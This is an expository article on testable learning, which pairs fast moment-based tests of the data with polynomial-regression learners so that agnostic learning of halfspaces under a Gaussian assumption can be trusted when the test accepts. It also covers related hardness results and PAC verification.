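# Testable Learning: Checking Distributional Assumptions Before Trusting a Learner

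## Why learning algorithms assume something about their data

Testable learning is a framework in computational learning theory, the study of what algorithms can learn from data and with what resources. Many learning algorithms are proven to work, but often only if the data follow a convenient distribution, most commonly the Gaussian (the bell curve, extended to many dimensions). When the data do not follow it, the proof does not apply. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, proposed pairing such an algorithm with a fast test of the data, so that a user can trust the output whenever the test accepts. Such a test is needed because these algorithms gain a lot from their assumptions, and it is hard to find out afterwards whether the assumptions were true.

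### Halfspaces and noisy labels

In classification, a learner receives labelled examples (x, y), where x is a point with d numerical coordinates, such as d measurements on a patient, and y is a label, +1 or −1, such as ill or healthy. The examples come independently from one unknown distribution over such pairs. The marginal is the distribution of the points without their labels. The learner must use the examples to produce a hypothesis, which is a rule that labels every possible point. The error of the hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same distribution.

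Much of the theory concerns halfspaces, a simple class of rules. A halfspace labels a point x according to which side of a hyperplane it lies on. The label is sign(w·x − t), where the vector w gives each coordinate a weight and t is a threshold. When t = 0, the hyperplane passes through the origin and the halfspace is called homogeneous. The Perceptron algorithm of the 1950s and support vector machines both learn halfspaces.

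In one dimension, a halfspace is a cut-off that labels the points on one side +1 and those on the other −1. Suppose the points are the numbers 1 to 10, all equally likely, and 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10 are labelled +1 while the rest are labelled −1. The rule "+1 above 5" gets 4 and 8 wrong, and no cut-off in either direction makes fewer than two mistakes. The lowest error that any function in the chosen class achieves on the labelled distribution is called opt, so for halfspaces opt is 20% here. Agnostic learning means finding a hypothesis with error at most opt + ε, where ε is the allowed excess error, while assuming nothing about the labels, which may be wrong at random or because an adversary chose them. With ε = 0.05, a learner on these ten numbers must return a rule with error at most 25%. In the realizable case, some function in the class fits all the labels, and opt = 0.

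Trying every cut-off is easy on a line. In d dimensions a hyperplane can split m points in roughly m^d ways, and the search becomes hopeless. The shortage is of computing time and not of data: Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, note that O(d/ε²) examples are enough, while brute force takes time 2^Õ(d). (O hides a constant factor and Õ hides logarithmic factors as well. Ω plays the role of O in lower bounds, and 2^o(d) describes a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than d.)

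In the realizable case, the learner can avoid the search. Each example gives a linear inequality that w and t must satisfy, and linear programming solves them all in polynomial time, whatever the marginal distribution. Alman, Patel and Servedio (2026) recall this classical result in *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*. With a few wrong labels, the inequalities contradict each other, and the learner has to satisfy as many as it can. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) showed in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* that even when a monomial (an AND of a few coordinates, which is a very simple halfspace) fits all but a tiny fraction of the examples, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that fits noticeably more than the half that random guessing would fit.

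Their theorem does not cover learners that return a rule other than a halfspace. Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, covers them by assuming that no efficient algorithm can certify that random logical formulas built from XORs are far from satisfiable. Under this assumption, no efficient learner achieves error below 1/2 − 1/d^c, for any constant c > 0, even with the promise that opt is below some tiny constant.

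### What the Gaussian assumption buys

Now suppose the marginal is the standard Gaussian, in which the coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the labels are still arbitrary. Agnostic learning of halfspaces then takes time d^Õ(1/ε²), which a finer analysis improves to d^O(1/ε²). The method fits a polynomial to the labels, which is tractable. It works because, under the Gaussian, a polynomial of degree about 1/ε² closely approximates any halfspace on average. Such a polynomial has roughly d^(1/ε²) coefficients, which accounts for the running time.

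For any fixed ε, this bound is polynomial in d, but the exponent can be large. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the bound is d^100, which drops below 2^d only when d passes about 1,000. The assumption changes how the running time grows with the dimension. The bound has also lasted. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (Tikhonov and Vasilyan, 2026) improved the running time of learners that must return a halfspace from d^O(1/ε⁴) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε⁶) to d^O(1/ε²) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε^2.5). The new dependence on dimension only matches that of the older method, which outputs the sign of a polynomial. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (November 2026) still uses a 2010 analysis of polynomial fitting as its benchmark.

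Without the assumption, no known algorithm for agnostic learning of halfspaces runs in time 2^o(d). Rubinfeld and Vasilyan wrote this in 2022, after decades of research, and it appears to still be true in late 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of AI-found results in theoretical computer science and neighbouring fields up to October 7, has no title on agnostic learning of halfspaces. The closest result is by Alman and colleagues, who learn any Boolean function of k halfspaces in time 2^(√d·(log d)^O(k)) under every marginal. Theirs was the first 2^o(d) algorithm even for an intersection of two halfspaces, but it needs labels without noise.

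For richer classes, the assumption determines whether learning is possible. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan give the example of convex sets, where the rule labels points +1 inside some convex region and −1 outside. If all the points lie on a sphere, then for any finite selection of them, some convex region contains exactly those points and none of the others. The labels seen so far therefore give no information about the next one, and no finite number of examples is enough. If the points follow a Gaussian distribution, an algorithm can learn convex sets in time d^Õ(√d/ε⁴).

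### Evidence that a problem is hard

Lower bounds in this field come in three kinds, which rule out different things. An information-theoretic bound shows that with too few examples, every algorithm fails however long it runs, because two situations that call for different answers produce the same data. A statistical query (SQ) bound applies only to algorithms that use the data through estimated averages and never look at individual examples. This family includes the polynomial-fitting method, and the bound needs no unproved assumption. A cryptographic bound applies to every algorithm. It is proved by a reduction, which shows that a fast learner would also solve a problem on which cryptographers rely, so the bound depends on the belief that this problem is hard.

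For halfspaces under the Gaussian, the SQ bound is d^Ω(1/ε²), the same form as the best algorithm's running time. The cryptographic evidence comes from Learning With Errors (LWE), the problem of telling noisy inner products with a secret vector, computed modulo a number q, from purely random numbers. The reduction by Diakonikolas and colleagues takes Gaussian points, cuts space into parallel bands across a secret direction, and labels the bands +1 and −1 in turn. If LWE is hard, no fast algorithm can tell these labels from coin flips. Yet some halfspace agrees with the striped labels slightly more often than chance, by an amount proportional to the width of a band. An agnostic learner whose excess error is smaller than this advantage must therefore beat chance on the striped labels, but no rule can beat chance on coin flips. Measuring the learner's error would distinguish the two cases, so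 the learner cannot be fast if LWE is hard.

The resulting lower bound is d^Ω(1/(ε√log d)^α) for every constant α < 2. It holds for ε below about 1/√log d, down to the point where the bound is nearly 2^d. It assumes that no algorithm solves LWE in time 2^(d^(1−Ω(1))), where the exponent is a smaller power of d. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (2022) has a similar bound with an exponent close to 1/ε². The stripes argument needed halfspaces with non-zero thresholds. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extended the hardness to homogeneous halfspaces. It proved, under the same LWE assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm reaches excess error 1/(log d)^(1/2+c) for any c > 0.

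Many lower bounds rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses have three variables each, needs time 2^(cn) on n variables for some constant c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that runs in time 2^O(n·log log n/√log n), up to polynomial factors, as Lance Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Lower bounds for testable learning can therefore no longer rest on it. The hardness results above instead rest on NP-hardness, random XOR formulas, LWE and lattice problems, or the restriction to statistical queries.

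The refutation weakens the common inference from NP-hardness to exponential running time. In May 2026 Tikhonov and Vasilyan could still write that agnostic learning of halfspaces without assumptions is NP-hard and that researchers therefore believe it takes time exponential in d. But NP-hardness alone rules out only polynomial time, and only if P ≠ NP. No one has yet found a 2^o(d) algorithm, but one would contradict no theorem. The new 3-SAT algorithm does not automatically provide one. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for Subset Sum or the Traveling Salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. A translation of halfspace learning would have to avoid the same problem.

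No attack has broken LWE this year. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation that ChatGPT wrote under Smart's prompting, applies the 3-SAT method to structured versions of LWE. The gain is a factor of about √log in the exponent, far too little to break the assumption. In August, three researchers showed that a claimed polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems cannot work, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

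### Why held-out data do not settle the matter

A practitioner may object that judging a classifier requires none of this theory. They can train it on some of the labelled examples and count its mistakes on the rest. With 10,000 held-out examples, this estimates the error to within about one percentage point, whatever the marginal distribution of the inputs.

An agnostic learner has to come close to opt, but held-out data do not reveal opt, as Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2022) point out in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning*. Suppose the measured error is 30%. The labels may have come from a halfspace and then had 30% of them flipped by chance, in which case opt is 30% and no learner could have done better. Or another halfspace may have an error of 5%, and the learner missed it. The held-out error is the same in both cases. Testing more halfspaces can lower the known upper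 bound on opt, but establishing a lower bound requires showing that no halfspace does better, which is a computationally infeasible search. Under the assumption in Daniely's theorem, a halfspace with 1% error may exist while every efficient learner ends up with an error near 50%, so the labels look like noise to the user.

This difficulty does not arise in the realizable case, where opt = 0, because the learner only needs an error of at most ε, which the user can check directly on held-out data. A measured error safely below ε is also enough when opt is unknown, since opt cannot be negative. When the labels are so noisy that even a good classifier errs often, the user needs some other reason to believe that an error of 30% is close to the best possible. A theorem about Gaussian data provides such a reason if the user's data are Gaussian.

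### Why nobody can test the assumption directly

The obvious remedy is to test whether the data are Gaussian. The standard measure of how far apart two distributions are is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A useful tester would accept Gaussian data and reject any marginal more than some ε from the Gaussian.

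No tester can verify from a sample that a distribution is close to Gaussian in total variation distance, even in one dimension. Gollakota and colleagues give a short proof. Let m be the number of examples the tester sees. Draw about m² points from the Gaussian, fix them, and consider the uniform distribution on this list. A sample of size m from the list will probably contain no point twice, by the calculation behind the birthday paradox. For m = 1,000 and a list of 50 million points, the chance of any repetition is about 1%. A sample without repetitions has exactly the same distribution as m fresh Gaussian draws, because the points on the list were themselves drawn from the Gaussian. So a tester that accepts Gaussian data must also accept most such lists. Yet the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, because a point drawn from the uniform distribution is always on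 the list, while a point drawn from the Gaussian has probability 0 of being on it. A larger sample does not help, because the same argument works with a longer list. The bound is information-theoretic, so it holds regardless of computing power.

On a finite domain the test becomes possible but still needs too many samples to be practical. The usual discrete counterpart of the Gaussian is the uniform distribution on the d-bit cube, the set of all strings of d zeros and ones. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, cite the known result that testing uniformity there takes on the order of 2^(d/2) samples. The reason is again the birthday paradox. A distribution that is uniform on a random half of the strings can be distinguished from the uniform distribution on all of them only through repetitions, which are rare until the sample size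 reaches about the square root of the number of strings. For d = 100 that means around 10^15 examples. For the Gaussian case, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan considered a more lenient measure, earth-mover distance, which counts how far probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. They found that testing still takes time exponential in d, even when the data is confined to a box.

Total variation distance is so demanding because it takes every event into account, including membership of an arbitrary list of 50 million points. In 100 dimensions, every halfspace contains very nearly the same share of the listed points as of the Gaussian. So although no tester can distinguish samples from the list from Gaussian samples, the difference matters little to someone who only wants a good halfspace. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan therefore let their tester accept a marginal that is far from Gaussian,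 provided that the learner's error guarantee still holds on it.

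## What a tester-learner pair must guarantee

A definition built on this idea has to fix how often the test may go wrong and what a user may conclude from its answer. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan start from a class of functions, a target distribution such as the standard Gaussian, and a learner A that already works on the target. That is, whenever the marginal is the target distribution, A outputs a hypothesis with error at most opt + ε, except with probability δ. They add a tester T, which draws examples from the same source as A and answers yes or no. T and A form a tester-learner pair if they meet two conditions:

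- Soundness (originally "composability"): take any distribution over labelled examples, with any marginal and any labels. If T answers yes on it with probability at least 1/4, then A, run on examples from it, outputs a hypothesis with error at most opt + ε with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Completeness: take any distribution over labelled examples whose marginal is exactly the target distribution. T answers yes on it with probability at least 3/4.

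The probabilities are over the random draw of the examples and any coin flips inside the algorithms. Soundness must hold for every marginal, while completeness must hold for only one. Both conditions allow arbitrary labels. The value of opt depends on the distribution that generates the data, so the benchmark changes with that distribution. The running time of a pair is the total for T and A.

Soundness requires T to answer "no" with probability greater than 3/4 on any distribution where A would miss its error bound with probability above δ. T may answer "yes" about half the time on some other distributions. A must meet its error bound with probability at least 1 − δ on those, so either answer is harmless.

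### Raising the confidence

A tester that rejects one Gaussian data set in four is not much use, but a modest number of repetitions fixes this. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan run T on r fresh samples and accept if at least half of the runs accept. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency strays from the true probability, the fraction of runs that accept is within 1/6 of T's acceptance probability except with probability at most 2e^(−r/18). For r = 100 this is below 0.8%, so Gaussian data now pass more than 99% of the time. Repetition also improves soundness. If the repeated tester accepts a distribution more than about 1.2% of the time, a single run must accept it at least a quarter of the time, so A works on that distribution. Any two constants with a gap between them could replace 1/4 and 3/4.

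The learner's failure probability falls in a similar way if we run A several times and keep the hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on held-out examples. If one run fails with probability 0.1, three independent runs all fail with probability 0.001. Held-out data are enough to choose the best of the three hypotheses because the choice depends only on their errors, not on opt.

### One algorithm instead of two

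Later papers usually merge the pair into a single tester-learner, which takes a sample and either rejects it or accepts and outputs a hypothesis. In the version of Bun and colleagues, two conditions must both hold with probability at least 1 − δ: any hypothesis it outputs has error at most opt + ε, and it accepts if the marginal is the target distribution. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues, 2023) calls the merged form an equivalent reframing of the original, and a short calculation confirms this.

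A tester-learner pair can be turned into a single algorithm that runs the repeated tester, rejects if the tester rejects, and otherwise runs A on fresh examples and outputs A's hypothesis. If the repeated tester accepts a distribution with probability more than 1.2%, A fails on that distribution with probability at most δ. On any other distribution, the tester accepts with probability at most 1.2%. The combined algorithm therefore accepts and outputs a bad hypothesis with probability at most the larger of δ and 1.2%.

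In the other direction, let T run the single algorithm and answer yes when it accepts. Let A run it on fresh samples until it accepts, stopping after 20 attempts. Suppose δ = 0.01 and T answers yes on some distribution at least a quarter of the time. Each run has at most a 1% chance of accepting with a bad hypothesis, so at most 4% of accepted runs are bad. The chance that all 20 attempts end in rejection is about 0.3%. A therefore fails less than 5% of the time, and a smaller δ reduces this further.

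The guarantee of 1 − δ applies to the whole procedure, not to accepted samples alone. Suppose that on some distribution the algorithm accepts 1% of the time, always with a bad hypothesis. This satisfies the definition with δ = 0.01, although every hypothesis the user sees from this distribution is bad. A guarantee that held conditional on acceptance would be hard to achieve. Suppose half of the points are Gaussian and the other half lie in a distant cluster, which the tester would reject if it appeared in the sample. A sample of m points misses the cluster with probability 2^(−m). The tester should then accept, because every point in the sample is Gaussian, but the sample gives the learner no information about the labels in the cluster.

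So a user should not keep resampling after rejections until a sample passes. If each attempt has a 1% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one in a hundred attempts is about 63%. The loop in the conversion above is safe only because soundness there concerns distributions that pass at least a quarter of the time.

In the pair version, T and A may use different samples, so T's answer concerns the source of the data more than any particular data set, as Gollakota and colleagues pointed out in 2022. Their own algorithms give a stronger guarantee because T and A share one sample. If T accepts that sample, A succeeds on it and, with high probability, on the distribution it came from.

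Testers also differ in whether they look at the labels, which the definition allows. If a tester uses only the points and a marginal passes often enough, soundness holds for every labelling of that marginal. A hospital with one set of patient measurements and ten diagnoses to predict could therefore run one test for all ten. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prefer testers that ignore labels because the guarantee is easier to interpret.

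Labels can also make the problem trivial. In the realizable case, a tester that sees the labels can measure the hypothesis's error on held-out data and compare it with the best possible error, which is zero, so it never has to check the marginal. *Relatively Smart* (2026), a paper on learning that adapts to each distribution, gives this as the reason research on testable learning concentrates on the agnostic case.

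### What acceptance and rejection mean

Completeness and soundness each rule out a trivial tester. A tester that always accepts is complete, but soundness then requires A to reach error opt + ε on every distribution. That is agnostic learning with no distributional assumption, and no known algorithm does it for halfspaces in time 2^o(d). A tester that always rejects is sound, because soundness only applies when the tester accepts, but it fails completeness because it rejects Gaussian data.

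A tester that passes Gaussian data with probability 3/4 also passes the long list of Gaussian points from the previous section with probability at least about 0.74. This is well above 1/4, so soundness requires A to reach opt + ε on the list as well. This requirement causes no trouble for halfspaces, but it can be very hard to meet for a class that can pick out individual points on the list.

If the tester passes Gaussian data 99% of the time, a rejection is good evidence that the data are not Gaussian, but it is no evidence that A would have done badly. Suppose all the points lie in two tight clusters and every label is +1. A halfspace with its threshold far to one side fits the data perfectly, and almost any learner would find it. A tester that ignores the labels may still reject, because two clusters look nothing like a Gaussian. The definition allows this because completeness limits rejections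 only for data from the exact target distribution, although later testers accept whole families of distributions.

After a rejection, the user has the same options as they would without the tester. They can run a slower learner that needs no assumption, or use A's output without a guarantee.

### Near-optimal does not mean accurate

Suppose opt = 0.40 and ε = 0.01. The tester-learner may then accept and output a hypothesis that is wrong 41% of the time without violating its guarantee. This is only slightly better than a coin flip, but the user learns that no halfspace would do much better.

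In general, if an accepted hypothesis has error e, then opt is at least e − ε. Held-out data alone cannot give this lower bound. A tester also cannot decide from the measured error alone, because soundness may require it to reject and completeness may require it to accept at the same error. When a valid tester-learner accepts and the error is still 41%, the user can conclude, with confidence 1 − δ, that halfspaces are the limiting factor. It then makes sense to try a richer class or better measurements, because searching longer among halfspaces could reduce the error by at most one percentage point.

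The definition also works with weaker benchmarks. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* allows an error of ψ(opt) + ε for a chosen function ψ, and Bun and colleagues consider multiples such as 3·opt + ε. With ε = 0.01, the bound 3·opt + ε is 7% when opt is 2%, but it exceeds 100% when opt is 40% and so no longer limits the error. The lower bound on opt also weakens to (e − ε)/3.

### What acceptance leaves uncertified

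A tester can accept data that are not Gaussian, as the list of points shows. The error bound holds only for new examples from the distribution that produced the sample, so a classifier trained on one hospital's patients has no guarantee at another hospital, or at the same one after its admissions change. A guarantee that covers such changes needs a different learning model, with data from both distributions. Both conditions also assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, so they do not cover a data set with many copies of the same patient, or one collected while the population was changing.

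A tester-learner can still be used to learn something about the marginal itself. Bun and colleagues measure how far apart two distributions are by their fooling distance with respect to a class, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the +1 side of any single function in the class. Their test works with any tester-learner. It mixes the user's points, labelled +1, with an equal number of fresh draws from the target distribution, labelled −1, and runs the tester-learner on the mixture. If the two distributions are identical, the labels are independent of the points and every hypothesis has error 1/2. If some halfspace contains 60% of the user's points but only 50% of the Gaussian, that halfspace has error 0.45 on the mixture. A tester-learner with ε = 0.01 must then either reject or output a hypothesis with error at most 0.46, which is easy to distinguish from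 1/2 using held-out examples. So if the tester-learner accepts and its hypothesis has error close to 1/2, no halfspace separates the data from the Gaussian by much.

### Distribution testers and PAC verification

If a general-purpose distribution tester accepts, the marginal is close to the target in a strict measure such as total variation distance, and any later analysis can rely on this. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan call their testers application-targeted. Acceptance by one of these supports only one learner, one class and one value of ε, so a user who changes the class needs a new test. But these testers can run much faster than general-purpose ones, which take 2^Ω(d) time where they exist at all.

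The same kind of guarantee makes sense outside learning. In *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing*, Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) describe a general "testable algorithm" that, on every input, either answers correctly or abstains, and that must answer when its assumptions hold. They apply it to deciding whether a function is a halfspace or far from every halfspace. Their companion paper, *Testable Testing* (2026), gives such an algorithm three possible outputs: accept, reject and abstain. "Reject" in testable learning corresponds to "abstain" here, because both mean that the algorithm withholds an answer. For halfspaces under the Gaussian, with ε fixed, their algorithm uses O(d^(2/3)) labels at points it chooses, while testers without any assumption need roughly d.

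PAC verification, named after the standard "probably approximately correct" model of learning from examples, addresses distrust of whoever trains the model, rather than of a distributional assumption. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) considers a client who pays a company to train a classifier. Cryptographic proofs can show that the company ran the promised computation, but not that its training data were good. In the paper's model, a verifier with limited resources exchanges messages with an untrusted prover, then outputs a hypothesis or rejects. If the prover is honest, the verifier must output a hypothesis with error at most opt + ε with high probability. If the prover is dishonest, even with unlimited computing power, the verifier must almost never output a hypothesis with error above that bound.

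The error criterion and the main difficulty are the same as in testable learning. The difficulty is that a verifier can estimate the proposed hypothesis's error from O(1/ε²) examples but cannot estimate opt this way.

Interactive proofs and tester-learners handle the search for the best function differently. In a simple protocol from *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), the verifier draws a labelled sample and sends it to the prover. The prover returns a hypothesis and then proves interactively that no function in the class fits that sample much better. The prover therefore has to find the best function. A tester-learner has no prover, so it avoids the search by exploiting structure in the data when its test finds enough of it.

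Rejection also means different things in the two models. In PAC verification without distributional assumptions, an honest prover must succeed on every distribution, so a rejection suggests that the prover did not follow the protocol. In testable learning, it suggests that the data do not satisfy the distributional assumption. Work on testable learning mostly tries to reduce running time, while Goldwasser and colleagues focus on how many examples the verifier needs. They construct one class for which verifying takes significantly fewer examples than learning, and another for which it takes as many, up to a logarithmic factor.

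Bun and colleagues combine the two models in what they call testable verification. The verifier only needs to accept an honest prover when the marginal is the target distribution, but no prover may make it accept a bad hypothesis on any distribution.

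## The moment test followed by polynomial regression

In most tester-learners so far, as Bun and colleagues note, the tester estimates moments of the data and the learner fits a polynomial to the labels. A moment is the average of a product of powers of the coordinates, such as x₁²x₂⁴, and its degree is the sum of the powers, here 6. For the standard Gaussian, the moment is 0 if any coordinate has an odd power. Otherwise it is the product of one factor for each coordinate (1 for a square, 3 for a fourth power, 15 for a sixth, 945 for a tenth), so the average of x₁²x₂⁴ is 1 · 3 = 3.

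Data can have the right low-degree moments and still be far from Gaussian. Suppose each coordinate independently equals 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. All moments up to degree 5 match those of a Gaussian exactly, although each coordinate takes only three values. More generally, *Testably Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2024) points out that an exact match up to degree k does not guarantee that any k of the coordinates are jointly Gaussian. A moment test accepts all such data, so the learner must succeed on them too.

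### The algorithm

In the version of Gollakota and colleagues, the tester and the learner share one sample of m labelled examples. The user fixes a degree k and a slack δ. (From here on, δ is this slack and not a failure probability.)

1. For every product of powers of degree at most k, compute its average over the m points.
2. Compare each average with its Gaussian value, and reject if any of them is off by more than δ.
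3. Otherwise, find the polynomial p of degree at most k that minimises the average of |p(x) − y| over the sample.
4. Among all cut-offs s between −1 and 1, pick the one for which the rule sign(p(x) − s) makes the fewest mistakes on the sample, and output that rule.

Steps 1 and 2 ignore the labels. Steps 3 and 4 are the polynomial regression algorithm from *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (Kalai, Klivans and colleagues, 2006), unchanged. A polynomial is linear in its coefficients, so the learner replaces each point with the list of its monomials (the products of powers) and finds the best weight for each. To handle the absolute value, it adds one variable u for each example, requires −u ≤ p(x) − y ≤ u, and minimises the sum of the u's. This is a linear program, which can be solved in time polynomial in the number of examples and monomials.

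Least squares would be simpler, but squared loss gives too much weight to wrong labels. At a point where p(x) = 5, flipping the label from +1 to −1 raises the squared loss from 16 to 36, but the absolute loss only from 4 to 6. In general, a flip changes the squared loss by 4|p(x)|, which has no upper limit, and the absolute loss by at most 2. An adversary can therefore greatly distort a least-squares fit by flipping labels where the polynomial is large. For squared loss, Kalai and colleagues prove only an error of O(opt + ε). For one classical variant, their bound is 8·opt + ε, which is no better than guessing once opt reaches 1/16.

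They also observe that a standard support vector machine package with a polynomial kernel and no regularisation can do all of step 3 except choose the cut-off, which needs extra code. The kernel trick usually saves work by avoiding the long list of monomials, but it saves none here because the proof needs d^O(k) examples anyway.

### Why acceptance guarantees a near-optimal rule

Let f be the best halfspace for the user's data, with error opt. The soundness proof relies on a pair of sandwiching polynomials, p_l and p_u, of degree at most k. They satisfy p_l(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_u(x) at every point x, and their averages under the Gaussian are close. For halfspaces, such pairs exist once k is of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses only the fact that these polynomials exist, and the algorithm never computes them.

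A small example shows what a pair looks like. Take the halfspace that labels x as +1 when w·x ≥ 3, where w has length 1, and write z for w·x. Let p_l be the constant −1, and let

p_u = 0.18z² + 0.12z − 0.98.

This equals 2((3z + 1)/10)² − 1, so it never drops below −1, and it is at least 1 whenever z ≥ 3. It therefore lies on or above f everywhere. Under the Gaussian, z has mean 0 and variance 1, so the average of p_u is −0.80. The average gap between the two polynomials is 0.20.

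The gap g = p_u − p_l is a polynomial, so its average is a weighted sum of moments. If every moment of the sample is within δ of its Gaussian value, the average of g over the sample exceeds its Gaussian average by at most δ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, excluding the constant term. The constant term adds no error because its average is the same under any distribution. In the example with d = 1, the coefficients 0.18 and 0.12 sum to 0.30. With δ = 0.1, the average gap on any sample that passes the test is at most 0.23, whatever distribution the sample came from.

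For the general proof, suppose the Gaussian average of g is at most ε/2 and δ is small enough that the moment errors add at most another ε/2. Then the average of g over an accepted sample is at most ε. At each sample point, f(x) lies between p_l(x) and p_u(x), so |p_u(x) − f(x)| is at most g(x). Hence p_u approximates f on the user's data with an average absolute error of at most ε.

This step needs more than a polynomial q that is close to f on average under the Gaussian. Because |q − f| is not a polynomial, the moments do not determine its average, so q could be far from f on data that pass the test. The sandwich avoids this by bounding the approximation error with something the tester has measured. Some classes with good approximating polynomials have no efficient tester-learner, as Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved for convex sets under the Gaussian.

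The rest is the analysis of Kalai and colleagues, applied to the sample. The learner minimises absolute loss over all polynomials of degree at most k, and p_u is one of the candidates. So, with all averages over the sample,

average |p − y| ≤ average |p_u − y| ≤ average |f − y| + average |p_u − f|.

Each mistake of f adds 2 to the sum of |f − y|, because the labels are +1 and −1. The right-hand side is therefore at most twice the error of f on the sample, plus ε.

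Step 4 turns this bound on the loss into a bound on mistakes. If the cut-off s is chosen uniformly at random between −1 and 1, the rule sign(p(x) − s) mislabels an example only when s falls between p(x) and y, which happens with probability at most |p(x) − y|/2. For instance, if p(x) = 0.4 and y = +1, the rule errs when s is above 0.4, which has probability 0.3. The expected error of a random cut-off is thus at most half the average loss, and the best cut-off does at least as well. The output rule's error on the sample is therefore at most the error of f on the sample plus ε/2.

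The last step is to extend the error bound from the sample to new examples. The halfspace f does not depend on the sample, so by Hoeffding's inequality its sample error is within ε/4 of opt once m is a large enough multiple of 1/ε². The output rule depends on the sample, but it is the sign of a polynomial with d^O(k) coefficients. By standard VC theory, which bounds how badly a class of limited complexity can overfit, its true error is within ε/4 of its sample error for every distribution when m is at least d^O(k)/ε². The output rule's true error is therefore at most opt + ε/4 + ε/2 + ε/4 = opt + ε. The proof uses the Gaussian only through the average of g.

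### The slack and the sample size

How small the slack must be for soundness depends on the coefficients. In d dimensions, z² = (w·x)² expands into products of pairs of coordinates, and the absolute values of its coefficients sum to (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)², which can be as large as d. For d = 100, the sum in the example can reach 0.18 · 100 + 0.12 · 10 = 19.2. A slack of 0.1 would then add 1.9 to the bound on the gap and make it useless, while a slack of 0.001 would add only 0.02. For z^j the sum can reach d^(j/2), so higher degrees need a much smaller slack.

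Completeness requires that a sample of truly Gaussian data passes. Because sample averages fluctuate, this sets a lower limit on the slack, which only a larger sample can reduce. The fourth power of a Gaussian coordinate has a standard deviation of about 9.8, so its average over a million points is typically off by 0.01. For the tenth power, the standard deviation is about 25,600 and the average over the same number of points is typically off by 26.

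Since the moments differ so much in scale, Gollakota and colleagues let the slack depend on the degree j of the moment. For one halfspace under the Gaussian they use

j! / (2k · d^j · (C√k)^(j+1)),

where C is a constant. They then bound the chance that any one moment of a Gaussian sample is off by more than this, using Chebyshev's inequality, and add up these chances over all the moments. A sample of size (dk)^O(k), which they write as d^Õ(k), is enough for Gaussian data to pass with high probability. The time is then m + d^O(k) up to polynomial factors, where m is the sample size.

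These formulas require a lot of data even at low degree. With d = 100, k = 4 and C = 1, the slack for fourth-degree moments is about 10⁻⁹, and it takes around 10²⁰ points to bring the typical error of one fourth-power average down to that level. Part of this sample size comes from a convenient but loose step in the proof, which bounds a coefficient sum by d^j where d^(j/2) would be enough. The tighter bound raises the slack to about 10⁻⁵ and reduces the sample to about 10¹² points, still far more than most users have.

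### Two routes to the degree

The exponent of the running time is essentially the degree k, so the dependence of k on ε matters most. The first tester-learner for halfspaces, by Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, needed k of order 1/ε⁴ up to logarithmic factors and so ran in time d^Õ(1/ε⁴). Gollakota and colleagues reduced this to d^Õ(1/ε²).

The original algorithm has the same outline, but its proof shows directly that halfspaces have good polynomial approximations on any data that pass the moment test, without using sandwiching polynomials. Most earlier proofs of this fact for the Gaussian relied on Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal only under the Gaussian, so those proofs fail when the data are only approximately Gaussian. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan started instead from an argument that uses two properties of the projection z = w·x: concentration, meaning that z is rarely large, and anticoncentration,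 meaning that few values of z fall in any short interval.

Both properties follow from the moments. For an even power j, the quantity z^j is a polynomial in the coordinates, so matching the moments keeps its average close to the Gaussian value, which makes large values of z rare. For anticoncentration, the proof covers an interval of width ε with a continuous trapezoid-shaped function and approximates the trapezoid by a polynomial. The average of that polynomial is nearly the same on the data as under the Gaussian. The Gaussian puts only O(ε) of its probability on the interval, so only an O(ε) fraction of the data can lie there.

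With these two properties in hand, the proof builds an approximation to the halfspace in two steps:

- It replaces the jump from −1 to +1 at the threshold by a straight ramp of width 2ε. The two functions differ only on the ramp, and by anticoncentration few points lie there.
- It approximates the ramp by a polynomial of degree D on a window from −W to W, with an error of order W/(εD). Outside the window the polynomial may grow fast, but concentration limits what the few points there can contribute.

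The fourth power arises because the window widens as k grows. An error of ε inside the window requires D to be at least of order W/ε². Moments up to degree k only confine z to a window with W of order √k, and D cannot exceed k. So k must be at least of order √k/ε², and therefore at least of order 1/ε⁴. At ε = 0.1, the paper's formulas give a moment degree of about 281,000 and a polynomial degree of about 122,000.

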